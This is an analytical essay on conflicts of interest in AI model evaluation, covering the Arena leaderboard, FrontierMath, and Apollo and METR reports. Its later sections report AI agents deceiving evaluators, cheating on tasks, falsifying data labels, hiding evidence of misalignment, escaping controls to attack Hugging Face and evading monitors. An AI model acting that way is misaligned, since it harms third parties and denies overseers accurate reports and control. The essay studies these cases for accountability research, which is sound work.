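Gujarat was also an extreme case, with dozens of small firms competing on price to produce reports that the regulator did not trust. The researchers warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors, and that the results could weaken over time if, for example, the back-checkers began colluding with the auditors. They estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and, much more tentatively, that it brought benefits of $7,300.

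### Bond ratings before and after 1974

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Until July 1974, Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged the investors who used its ratings. It then began to charge the companies that issued the bonds, a switch its rival Moody's had made four years earlier. Between the two switches, many bonds had one rating from an agency that charged issuers and another from an agency that charged investors.

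Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this overlap to isolate the effect of payment better than the Gujarat experiment could. While only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in bond quality can't explain this, because it would have raised Moody's ratings as well.

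S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where it could expect higher fees or where the issuer's credit was weaker, as we would expect if money was the reason. The effect was much smaller than the misreporting in Gujarat. In a summary of the study, Jiang and colleagues (2011) put the average increase at about a fifth of a rating category. This lowered a bond's interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, worth $51,000 a year to the issuer in 1974.

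But a higher rating may also be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) covers the same switches and finds that ratings came to predict default more accurately and earlier when issuers paid for them, compared with ratings paid for by investors. The more optimistic ratings also tended to go to companies that later earned higher profits. The paper attributes the improvement to a better flow of non-public information when the agency has a contract with the issuer. On this view, S&P had been too pessimistic because it lacked this information.

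Both effects could have occurred. The evidence on defaults is the better guide to accuracy because it compares ratings with what later happened to the bonds. The pattern across bonds is harder to interpret, since private information may matter most for companies with weak credit. The 1974 switch is good evidence that payment can change ratings, but much weaker evidence that it made them worse overall.

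More recent evidence points towards bias. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Griffin and Tang of one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations (securities backed by pools of debt). The agency's internal surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team did, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

Charging investors can also bias ratings. In a draft paper, *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, Fazeli (2020) found that the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors want good ratings on high-yield bonds because better ratings let them get around rules on how much capital they must hold against those bonds.

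### Financial auditors, reputation and lawsuits

Financial auditors depend on fees from the companies they audit, but they can be sued if they miss a serious problem. Researchers often study auditors' going-concern opinions, which warn that a company may not survive the next year. Companies have good reason to dislike these warnings, and an auditor that issues one is more likely to lose the client.

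Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, looked for effects of fee dependence in the local offices of the five largest accounting firms. Measured by clients' sales, the largest client accounted for less than 0.2 percent of a whole firm's business, but the average client accounted for about 8 percent of a local office's. In a sample of 2,439 companies with losses or negative cash flow, an office's larger clients were more likely to receive a warning than its smaller ones. Reynolds and Francis attribute this to the greater damage that large clients can do to an auditor. For example, the claim in a lawsuit over a 10 percent fall in the value of a company like General Motors could exceed the annual worldwide revenue of any of the five firms.

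Francis sent the draft to the US Securities and Exchange Commission while it was considering banning auditors from consulting for the companies they audit. In the accompanying letter, Francis argued that there was no evidence that dependence on fees from large clients made auditors lenient. Francis held a professorship named after KPMG, one of the five firms, which is a possible conflict of interest but not a reason to dismiss the data.

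Later results were mixed. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no link between going-concern opinions and fees of any kind. Lim (2016), in *Reexamining the influence of large clients on office-level auditor reporting decisions*, repeated Reynolds and Francis's analysis with newer data and actual fees, which they had had to estimate. Auditors were no more likely to warn about higher-paying clients and gave them more freedom over accruals, the accounting adjustments that managers can use to shift reported profits. In Australia, Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found fewer warnings where auditors earned more from other services to the same client.

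These studies compare clients that differ in many ways besides their fees, so changes in the law offer a better test. *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting* (2013) examines auditors' reporting after California in 1992 and New Jersey in 1995 sharply restricted third parties' ability to sue auditors for negligence. Auditors of companies in these two states became significantly less likely to issue going-concern opinions, compared with auditors of companies in other states. Legal liability therefore affected reporting even though clients paid the auditors both before and after the change.

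This fits the right side of the inequality well, though fewer warnings do not prove that auditors became less accurate. Fear of lawsuits may have led some auditors to warn too often, so the change in the law may have removed some needless warnings along with some necessary ones.

Reputation and liability sometimes fail. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing. Brundage and colleagues point out that the consulting put Arthur Andersen in a position to audit work it had helped design. They also note that official inspections of American auditors have continued to find carelessness and box-ticking since the reforms that followed Enron's collapse.

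### The case for developer-pays

One advantage of payment by the inspected company is that it funds skilled work. Underpayment was part of the problem in Gujarat, where the usual price did not cover the cost of taking samples. In AI, fees let an evaluator hire specialists and keep them between grants.

A paying client may also share more information. If the explanation for the improved bond ratings is right, a contract gave the agencies information that outsiders lacked. AI evaluators need access to unreleased models and confidential documents, and a developer may find it easier to give these to a contractor it works with regularly. Evaluators also need time to learn how the developer's systems work, and a new evaluator would have to spend that time again. Duflo and colleagues make a similar point about financial auditors, and suggest that assigning them for longer than a year may work better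 where learning a client's books takes a lot of effort.

Repeat business can reward accuracy as well as leniency. A company with nothing to hide gains little from a report that nobody believes, so it may pay more for an inspector with a reputation for honesty. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy charged higher prices. But companies have this incentive only if investors, regulators or customers can tell good inspectors from bad ones and care about the difference.

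### How AI testing differs

Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, so losing one as a client could hurt an evaluator much more than losing a typical client would hurt a large accounting firm. The evaluator could also lose access to that developer's future models. Brundage and colleagues note that this could pressure evaluators to avoid damaging findings. METR takes no fees, so the value of future fees in the inequality is zero in its case, but future access still has value.

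There are also few AI evaluators, so developers have fewer to shop among, but they can often choose to have no outside evaluation at all. A plant in Gujarat, by contrast, risked closure if it did not submit an audit. The European Union's code of practice requires independent external evaluations where developers can find qualified evaluators, but signing it is voluntary.

Standards are much less settled in AI evaluation. Gujarat's auditors measured airborne particles against a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a back-check could show that a reading was wrong. AI evaluators often use different tests and definitions of a dangerous capability, and many never state what would count as a failure. Honest experts can therefore reach different conclusions, which makes it more effective for developers to shop for a favourable evaluator and harder to prove that an evaluator softened its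 findings. The direction of the bias can also vary, because a developer may want a low score on a test of cyberattack skills and a high one on a test of mathematics.

AI evaluators also face weaker legal and professional penalties than financial auditors, who answer to regulators and courts. Evaluators mostly work under private, confidential contracts, and no comparable body inspects their work. Reputation may partly make up for this, since a small organisation known only for its evaluations could lose nearly everything after a scandal. Brundage and colleagues recommend research into other ways of paying evaluators, such as through insurers or a regulator's fund, but endorse none of them because evidence on how well they work is limited.

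Many AI findings are also hard to check later, partly because the developer may change the model during or soon after the evaluation. Some mistakes will come to light anyway. For example, if an evaluator reports that a model can't do a certain kind of programming, users may prove the evaluator wrong within days of release. But if the evaluator reports that a model is very unlikely to sabotage its developer, years without an incident would be weak evidence for that finding, because a model with a small but serious chance of sabotage would probably have the same record.

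## Is there evidence that developers' money or influence has changed AI evaluation results?

Nobody appears to have published a controlled experiment comparing evaluators paid by the developer with evaluators paid by a neutral fund, which would be the decisive evidence. Several teams would be randomly assigned to one funding source or the other, and would test the same version of a model with the same access and budget. Someone else would later repeat a sample of the tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. The experiment would be hard to run because a developer would have to agree to it, and there may be too few qualified evaluators to detect a modest bias.

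The existing evidence is indirect. Developers have influenced a prominent public ranking by choosing which of their results the public saw. There is no comparable evidence that a fee changed an evaluator's findings, and paid evaluators have published some results that their clients probably disliked.

The closest thing to a test of payment's effect is a simulation by Dave and colleagues. It models what they call evaluator capture, in which an evaluator depends so heavily on revenue from developers that its results become less informative. Developers in the simulation gain by submitting many versions of a model and keeping the best score. Dave and colleagues removed the usual delay in reporting results to show the effect at its most extreme. The simulation helps explain how capture could inflate scores, but we can't learn from it whether this has happened.

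### Meta's private tests before Llama 4

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public leaderboard that academic researchers launched in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that takes account of how strong each model's opponents were. On Arena's scale, and ignoring ties, the chance that model A beats model B is:

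1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

A 100-point lead therefore means winning about 64 percent of the votes, and a 10-point lead means winning about 51 percent.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these contests and records of 243 models from 42 developers. Arena leaves private tests out of the data it releases, so the researchers looked for them by sampling 5,864 contests on the site between January and March 2025 and asking the anonymous models which developer had trained them.

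"The Leaderboard Illusion" attributed 27 private models on Arena's main leaderboard to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had 10 private models, Amazon had seven, and academic labs had none. The attributions rely on models' answers about who made them, which can be wrong, and a few of those to Meta rest on only one or two answers. But Arena did not dispute this count in its point-by-point reply, though it disputed several other figures.

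Arena listed only publicly released models. A developer could therefore test many variants in private, release the highest-scoring one and leave the other scores unpublished. According to the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the developer that tested 27 variants then made one public, and it ranked second.

Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few contests. They had an interest in finding unfairness, so it helps that we can compare their estimates with those in Arena's opposing reply.

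### How much the best of 27 gains from luck

If Meta's 27 variants were equally good, their scores would still differ because each depends on a limited number of votes. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, each variant has about a 97.4 percent chance of scoring less than 1.95 standard deviations above its true level. The chance that all 27 do so is 0.974^27, or about 49 percent. The best score therefore has about an even chance of being at least 1.95 standard deviations too high, and on average it is about 2.0 standard deviations too high.

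Dave and colleagues estimate this effect by multiplying the standard deviation by √(2 ln N), where N is the number of variants. For 27 variants, this common approximation gives about 2.6 standard deviations, which is too high because the approximation becomes accurate only slowly as N grows.

To convert standard deviations into leaderboard points, we need to know how noisy the scores are. Singh and colleagues submitted the same small Cohere model twice without telling Arena. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points. If those are 95 percent margins, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 21 points too high.

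Arena's own simulation implies a smaller gain, about 11 points for the best of 50 variants with 3,000 votes, which corresponds to about 10 points for the best of 27. The estimates differ mainly because more votes reduce noise. A gain of 10 or 20 points would hardly matter between models with very different scores, but it could change the order of models with close scores, such as the four that ranked between the two identical copies of Cohere's model.

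Arena objected that the two copies' margins of error overlapped, so their scores were consistent with ordinary noise. This is true, but it doesn't answer the concern, because a developer that can choose among its results can benefit from ordinary noise.

### The dispute over larger effects

Singh and colleagues also reported much larger gains from a simulation, but their figures are inconsistent. They put the gain from testing 10 variants at about 100 points in one place, and the gain from testing 20 at about 50 in another. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, criticises a 100-point estimate because the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had picked. A wider curve would automatically have produced a larger gain. Singh and colleagues' paper describes a more elaborate procedure than that, with simulated contests and Bradley-Terry scores, but its conflicting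 figures are still a poor basis for estimating what happened with Llama 4.

Arena also pointed out that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants. If one variant is better than the others, a leaderboard is useful if it helps the developer find it. Singh and colleagues also tested this case, using two different versions of a larger Cohere model. The versions scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them, but we can't tell how much of this gap was luck.

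But a variant that is better at winning votes on Arena may not be better for other purposes. In April 2025, Arena said that Meta had submitted a custom version of Llama 4 Maverick, optimised for human preference, and should have made this clearer (statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, 2025). Arena then added the version that people could download. A score that belongs to a different model is more troubling than a lucky score, because extra votes would not correct it.

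Singh and colleagues also tested whether developers could gain by training on data from Arena, which gives them many of the prompts its visitors write. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a small model's training mix from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate against a rival model rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell slightly. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the result may not apply to the live leaderboard. The experiment shows that training can improve performance on one kind of test without improving general knowledge, but not that Google or OpenAI trained their models this way.

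### What Arena changed

Arena denied favouring large developers. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could test as many variants as the site had capacity for. It had helped Cohere test nine models before release in 2025, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI. Arena also promised that a future policy would explicitly say everyone could test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing policy had not made this clear. Some developers may therefore have missed the chance to test multiple variants, even though the policy allowed it.

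The operator, then called LMArena, issued a revised policy in May 2025. It had originally planned to mark scores as provisional only if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. Under the April 2026 version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, it marks the score of any privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. A developer that wants a score before public release must confirm in writing that the version under test is the one it will release. Arena also keeps a public list of the models it has retired from contests.

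Fresh votes are a good way to correct for luck, because a variant that was lucky in private testing is no more likely than any other to be lucky again. But if Arena combines old and new votes, the bias shrinks only gradually, with about half left once the number of votes has doubled.

Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish the score of every variant tested and to limit how many each developer could test at once, perhaps to three. Arena still allows multiple private variants and shares their results only with the developer, so readers of the leaderboard can't tell how many variants a developer tried before the listed model. Willison had criticised Arena's first response to the paper for skipping this issue, and argued that publishing the scores would help people judge how well developers are doing at building useful models.

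Meta gained its advantage by controlling which model it released and therefore which score became public. The case is good evidence for the selection effect in the previous section, but it provides little evidence about whether payment makes evaluators lenient, because no part of the dispute concerns a fee.

### OpenAI's role in FrontierMath

OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark built by Epoch AI, affected what readers were told about it. Epoch AI had approached several potential funders, and the investor Nat Friedman had supported an early pilot. The contract with OpenAI required Epoch AI to get permission before revealing the company's involvement. Epoch AI asked for permission before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but did not receive it until shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December, so for several weeks readers could not know that a developer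 had paid for the test.

OpenAI then reported that o3 had solved 25.2 percent of the problems, compared with 2.0 percent for the previous best model. Epoch AI disclosed the funding at about the same time, but explained who owned the questions and who could see the answers only in January 2025, after public criticism. OpenAI had the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 problems for which it would receive only the statements. Epoch AI was still finalising that set in January, so the set could not have been used to check the score that OpenAI announced in December.

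Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems were also unaware of OpenAI's role. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* cites an online post according to which more than 60 contributors had not known about it. Epoch AI's contract had kept it from naming OpenAI publicly, but Epoch AI acknowledged that it had always been free to tell contributors that the sponsor was an AI company.

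A developer with access to the answers could train a model on them, or use them to choose between versions of a model or to tune the harness. That possibility is not evidence that OpenAI did any of these things. The problem was that outsiders had to trust the company's score on a test that it had paid for, owned and run itself.

Epoch AI later tested o3 and got a lower score than OpenAI had reported. Crouse reported in *OpenAI's o3* that the model came third in Epoch AI's results, behind a more recent OpenAI model that scored between 15 and 19 percent. The gap does not prove that OpenAI had inflated its score, because the two tests differed in other ways. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a better harness or let the model compute for longer. OpenAI had also used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. Any of these differences could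 plausibly account for a large part of the gap. Epoch AI also published a result less flattering than its client's, which counts in its favour.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly from the start. Its later work suggests it has kept this promise. The FrontierMath results page has a notice about OpenAI's funding and access. Epoch AI also named the funder, Schmidt Sciences, at the top of its announcement of *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a collection of unsolved research problems. It charges for access to the programs that check proposed solutions, but has committed to selling that access to everyone on the same terms and never exclusively.

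This is close to what *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) recommends for companies that both evaluate models and sell data to their developers. The paper warns that such companies have an incentive to design tests that suit their clients' models, and proposes that evaluators publish a "Financial Incentive Statement". Its argument about incentives is sensible, but it doesn't measure whether any test was biased in this way. Disclosure gives readers a reason to treat OpenAI's FrontierMath scores with more caution, but it doesn't remove any advantage OpenAI has from seeing the questions. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, OpenAI still had exclusive access to part of the benchmark after a major revision in June 2026.

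In that revision, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 others, which together made up 42 percent of the benchmark. No evidence links these errors to OpenAI's funding. They may well have distorted scores more than the funding did, so a conflict of interest is not necessarily the main threat to a result.

### Unwelcome findings from paid evaluators

Some paid evaluators have published embarrassing results, which we would not expect if fees routinely silenced them. In July 2025, Epoch AI tested xAI's Grok 4 on the 48 private problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier and reported a score of 2 percent, or one correct answer. xAI had paid for the evaluation and supplied computing credits, but Epoch AI had signed no non-disclosure agreement and had committed to publishing the results however the model performed. Technical errors affected eight of the problems, and Epoch AI generally marked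 such attempts as wrong, so the score may have understated the model's ability. An evaluator eager to please its client could have used those errors as a reason to withhold the result.

Apollo Research summarises its longer record in *A Science of Scheming*. In May 2025 it tested an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. A year later, it found that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed. Apollo normally charges for such work, though the terms of these two evaluations are not public.

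The second finding casts doubt on the favourable results in Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, such as low rates of deception and little tendency towards reward hacking. Meta nevertheless published Apollo's finding in the same report and carried out a follow-up analysis.

Apollo has also refused to endorse results that look good. It declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In September, it found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had falsified data labels in only 0.17 percent of runs, but the model voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41 to 51 percent of samples. Because of this awareness and the three-day testing window, Apollo concluded that the low rate was not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, although a client would surely have preferred the result without that warning.

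These examples show that a developer's payment doesn't simply buy a good report. They can't rule out subtler effects, because we see only what evaluators and developers chose to publish. An evaluator might soften the wording of a bad result, or avoid a test that it expects the model to fail.

Some of the findings may also have done the developer little harm. The Claude Opus 4 result concerned an early snapshot, so Anthropic could still change the model before releasing it. A striking result about deception can help an evaluator's reputation, especially if the evaluator sells tools for monitoring deceptive models, as Apollo now does.

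Apollo's list of 18 assessments allows a rough check of whether it treats OpenAI, its most frequent client, more gently. Thirteen are of OpenAI models, three are of Anthropic models, and Meta and Google DeepMind have one each. The two record-setting findings concerned Anthropic and Meta models, while Apollo judged several OpenAI models to be broadly similar to their predecessors or to other leading models. Favouritism could produce this pattern, but so could real differences between the models, or OpenAI's frequent releases, since each new model is likely to resemble the last. Apollo has also been blunt about OpenAI's models, reporting in December 2024 that o1 used scheming as a strategy, and in February 2026 that GPT-5.3-Codex did better than human baselines on tests of its ability to sabotage AI research.

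### Two reports on GPT-5.6 Sol

METR and Apollo both tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR took no fee, while Apollo was probably paid, so the two evaluations look at first like a natural experiment on the effect of payment.

| | METR | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | No fee, but OpenAI has supplied access and tokens | Probably a fee; terms not public |
| Main question | How much software work can the model do alone? | Does the model deceive, scheme or commit sabotage? |
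| Comparison | Other models on METR's software tasks | Recent OpenAI models and pre-release checkpoints |
| Main result | No robust time horizon, because of a record rate of detected cheating | No evidence of substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the baselines |

The report from METR, the unpaid evaluator, seems harsher. METR wrote that the model had "overt undesirable propensities", including cheating and concealing misbehaviour. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents inside the company, including the model's attempts to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. Apollo's short summary has no examples as vivid as these.

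But the two evaluators tested for different things. METR focused on what the model could do, because it considers capability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models. Its software tasks gave the model many chances to cheat for a better score. Apollo looked for deception and sabotage, and its conclusion compared the model with its predecessors. A model can be no worse than its predecessors and still behave badly. In its September results for GPT-6 Astra, Apollo reported for comparison that GPT-5.6 Sol had falsified data labels in 36 percent of runs.

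METR's overall judgement was also milder than its findings about cheating suggest. It found the obvious misbehaviour reassuring because, if OpenAI could detect and report these incidents, it could probably also catch catastrophic misalignment, including tendencies such as systematic power-seeking. METR added that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model may have learned to avoid detection. This argument is plausible, but it depends partly on OpenAI having shared a fair selection of its internal incidents. METR could not check this from outside, so OpenAI could have influenced METR's judgement by choosing which incidents to share, even without paying it.

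The two organisations also differ in their methods, expertise and access, so with only one model to compare them on, we can't attribute any difference in their reports to the fee. Agreement between the reports would not have shown that payment was harmless either, since a lenient evaluator and a strict one can reach the same conclusion about different questions.

The comparison would be more useful if both evaluators ran the same tasks on the same version of the model, with equal access and time. They could then exchange transcripts and score them without knowing which organisation produced each one. Any remaining disagreement might reflect skill or judgement, so they would have to repeat the exercise across many models, ideally with more evaluators of each kind, before anyone could attribute it to payment.

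## Does refusing developers' money make an evaluator independent?

METR takes no fees from the companies it assesses, but it has described several other pressures on its work. It can study unreleased models only with their developers' consent, and it says its need for good working relationships with developers has affected how it designs assessments and what it argues about.

### A report that four companies could not veto

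In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the companies as a whole rather than any one model. METR designed the process so that it could repeat the assessment periodically instead of waiting for a model release.

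Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and answered questions about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report on all four companies, none of which had the right to approve it. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response, to correct details or add information.

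METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against the companies' efforts to stop them. It expected this to get worse within months. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), an update for its donors, summarises the supporting evidence. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the tasks or appear to finish them. The companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but the systems varied in quality and a person could disable or fool them. A company would not choose to advertise these findings, so the lack of a veto probably made a difference.

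### What METR conceded to the companies

METR wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". The most important of its reasons is that any company could leave silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its non-public information. A company could therefore read METR's private findings about it, dislike them and withdraw. If companies leave only when the findings are bad, those that stay will look safer than the industry as a whole. Four companies finished the pilot, but readers can't infer from this that only four started.

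Companies could also redact or anonymise their own non-public information. METR noted a redaction in the text only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledges was a subjective judgement. The report therefore omits a number of interesting details without showing where they were. These details supported METR's main claims, so removing them probably made the report less persuasive without changing its conclusions.

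METR set a relatively high threshold for contesting redactions, partly, it says, because it needs good relationships. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. This may have made it easier for rivals to take part in the same exercise, but the result will do little to help a customer or regulator find out which company has the weakest monitoring.

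In some cases, METR left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment. A careful evaluator would drop such claims anyway, so the omissions are a problem only if METR was less strict with flattering claims. In that case, the report would be too favourable even if every sentence in it was true.

METR stands by its claims and conclusions despite all this. Its frankness in publishing a list of its compromises is some reason to believe it. But people are poor judges of their own bias, and nobody else had the access to all four companies needed to check METR's conclusions. METR wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

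### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped its controls and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and outside investigators both published their findings on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The outside investigators, who took no payment from OpenAI, were two METR employees and one person from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research who was under contract to METR.

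METR had published its own ideas for such investigations on 28 July. According to The Decoder, it wanted AI companies to log incidents systematically and examine the most serious ones in depth, including what had motivated the agents. The next day, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, list them and explain what they left out. The questions covered:

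- which models took part in the attack
- what instructions the agents had
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they tried to conceal their actions
- whether they collaborated
- whether the test they were taking contributed to their behaviour

The first six questions closely match METR's own proposal, and OpenAI asked for the last one. That question was reasonable, and the investigators found that impossible tasks in the test had pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. It was also convenient for OpenAI, since outsiders had designed the test and any fault in it would not be OpenAI's alone.

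The agreement left out three questions from METR's proposal: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training and could be corrected. It also ruled out assessing the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes.

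OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model first gained administrator access to the affected software on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. According to OpenAI, agents had also been communicating through unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after 13 July, but the investigation's scope excluded both.

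The outside team could not check an important part of OpenAI's account because its review excluded training. MINT Research reports that OpenAI found rising rates of complex cheating in a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the incident, and wrote that this behaviour "was subsequently reinforced". The team also did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking the report's claims was not part of its work. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the outside work as an independent report that informed OpenAI's analysis. That description is fair, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the team had confirmed everything in OpenAI's account.

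Within the agreed scope, OpenAI gave the investigators more access as the work went on. The original plan was for two days on its premises with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After the investigators raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total, and gave them another 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. They also spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They could not query the model behind about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI said it had closed that model to its own researchers too.

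OpenAI had agreed from the start that the investigators could broadly describe the scope and terms of the work, but it could redact any other non-public information. For example, the private report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased others. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

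Wijk and colleagues say they knew, while drafting and negotiating redactions, that a harsh experience might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. This affected some of their judgement calls, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. Their concern differs from a fear of losing business, because even an evaluator with no interest in its own survival might go easier on a developer so that others keep volunteering for investigations, and could sincerely believe that this served the public.

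METR's work with OpenAI in 2026 shows how much an evaluator's position can vary when the fee stays at zero:

| | Frontier Risk Report, May | GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, June | Hugging Face investigation, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee paid to METR | None | None | None |
| Scope | AI agents inside four companies, through a process METR designed | Capability tests that METR chose | Seven agreed questions, within dates set by OpenAI |
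| OpenAI's power over the public text | No veto, but could redact or anonymise its own non-public information | Right to review and approve | Could redact non-public information other than the general scope and terms |

In May, METR called the absence of a veto a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. In June, OpenAI had a right of approval again, perhaps with good reason, since the work concerned a product it was about to launch. Still, METR's funding was the same in each case, so it can't explain the differences in OpenAI's control.

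### Free tokens and future access

The August investigators used about $400,000 of free API credits in six days' work, mostly to have AI agents analyse transcripts that were too long for three people to read. METR could probably have afforded to buy the credits itself. It announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in the previous six months, and the credits would have cost less than 1 percent of that.

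Some of what OpenAI supplied would have been harder to buy. The company raised the investigators' limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and let them use GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that normally block cybersecurity work. Without these concessions, they could not have analysed the full set of transcripts in the time they had.

Credits, unlike cash, can also be spent only on the donor's models. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, and about 5 percent of the agents in the attack were instances of the same model. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. A cash grant of the same size would have let them check the analysis with another company's model, if OpenAI had allowed its transcripts to be taken off its premises.

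Relying on developers for access is more serious than relying on them for tokens, because donors could pay for tokens but cannot provide access. If OpenAI stopped working with METR, METR could still test OpenAI's public models, but it could not see unreleased ones or read internal transcripts. Future access may be worth more to METR than a fee, because its influence comes largely from seeing things that others cannot.

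METR has some protection because it works with several developers. Its record since August also suggests that it can publish unwelcome findings and keep its access. In September, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate about the Hugging Face incident and wider patterns in the risks from AI agents. In October, METR published new vulnerabilities that it and Redwood Research had found in OpenAI's internal monitoring, so the August report evidently did not end the relationship. But the investigators wrote that report with the relationship in mind, and we can't tell how OpenAI would have reacted to a report written without that concern.

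### Donors and personal ties

METR's list of supporters is longer and more varied than that of Epoch AI, which depends heavily on Coefficient Giving. METR names more than a dozen foundations, pooled funds, government bodies and individuals. But the list gives no amounts, so outsiders can't tell whether a few of them provide most of the money.

Donors don't usually mind if a model fails a test, but they want to hear that their money achieved something. In its update for donors, METR describes the Frontier Risk Report as more rigorous than any earlier independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk. This may well be true, as few others have had comparable access. METR also praises the project for reaching a conclusion about risk "without the caveats needed by previous projects", but the update doesn't mention the silent exits, the redactions or the high bar for contesting them. METR probably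 meant caveats about the strength of its evidence, and the update links to the full report. But a donor who read only the update would get a more favourable impression of METR's independence than someone who read the report.

Personal ties are harder to measure. *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, lists many. According to the essay, METR's chief executive had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, and senior staff at the UK's AI Security Institute had led teams at the same companies. People have also moved the other way, including an Apollo employee who left for Google DeepMind.

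The essay gives three reasons why this matters, none of which requires anyone to be dishonest. Evaluators who share a culture with developers may worry about the same failures and miss the same ones. Evaluators with friends at a developer may want their conclusions to look reasonable to those friends. And evaluators who might later work for a developer could damage their careers by criticising it.

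Some readers of the essay objected that some overlap in staff is to be expected because expertise is rare and the field is small. One said that financial regulators hire from Wall Street for the same reason, and argued that critics should judge evaluators by what they do rather than whom they know. The point about expertise is right, and someone who has worked at a developer may also know which questions it would rather avoid. But we can judge evaluators by their actions only if we can see them, and much of what matters here, such as deciding not to contest a redaction, happens in private.

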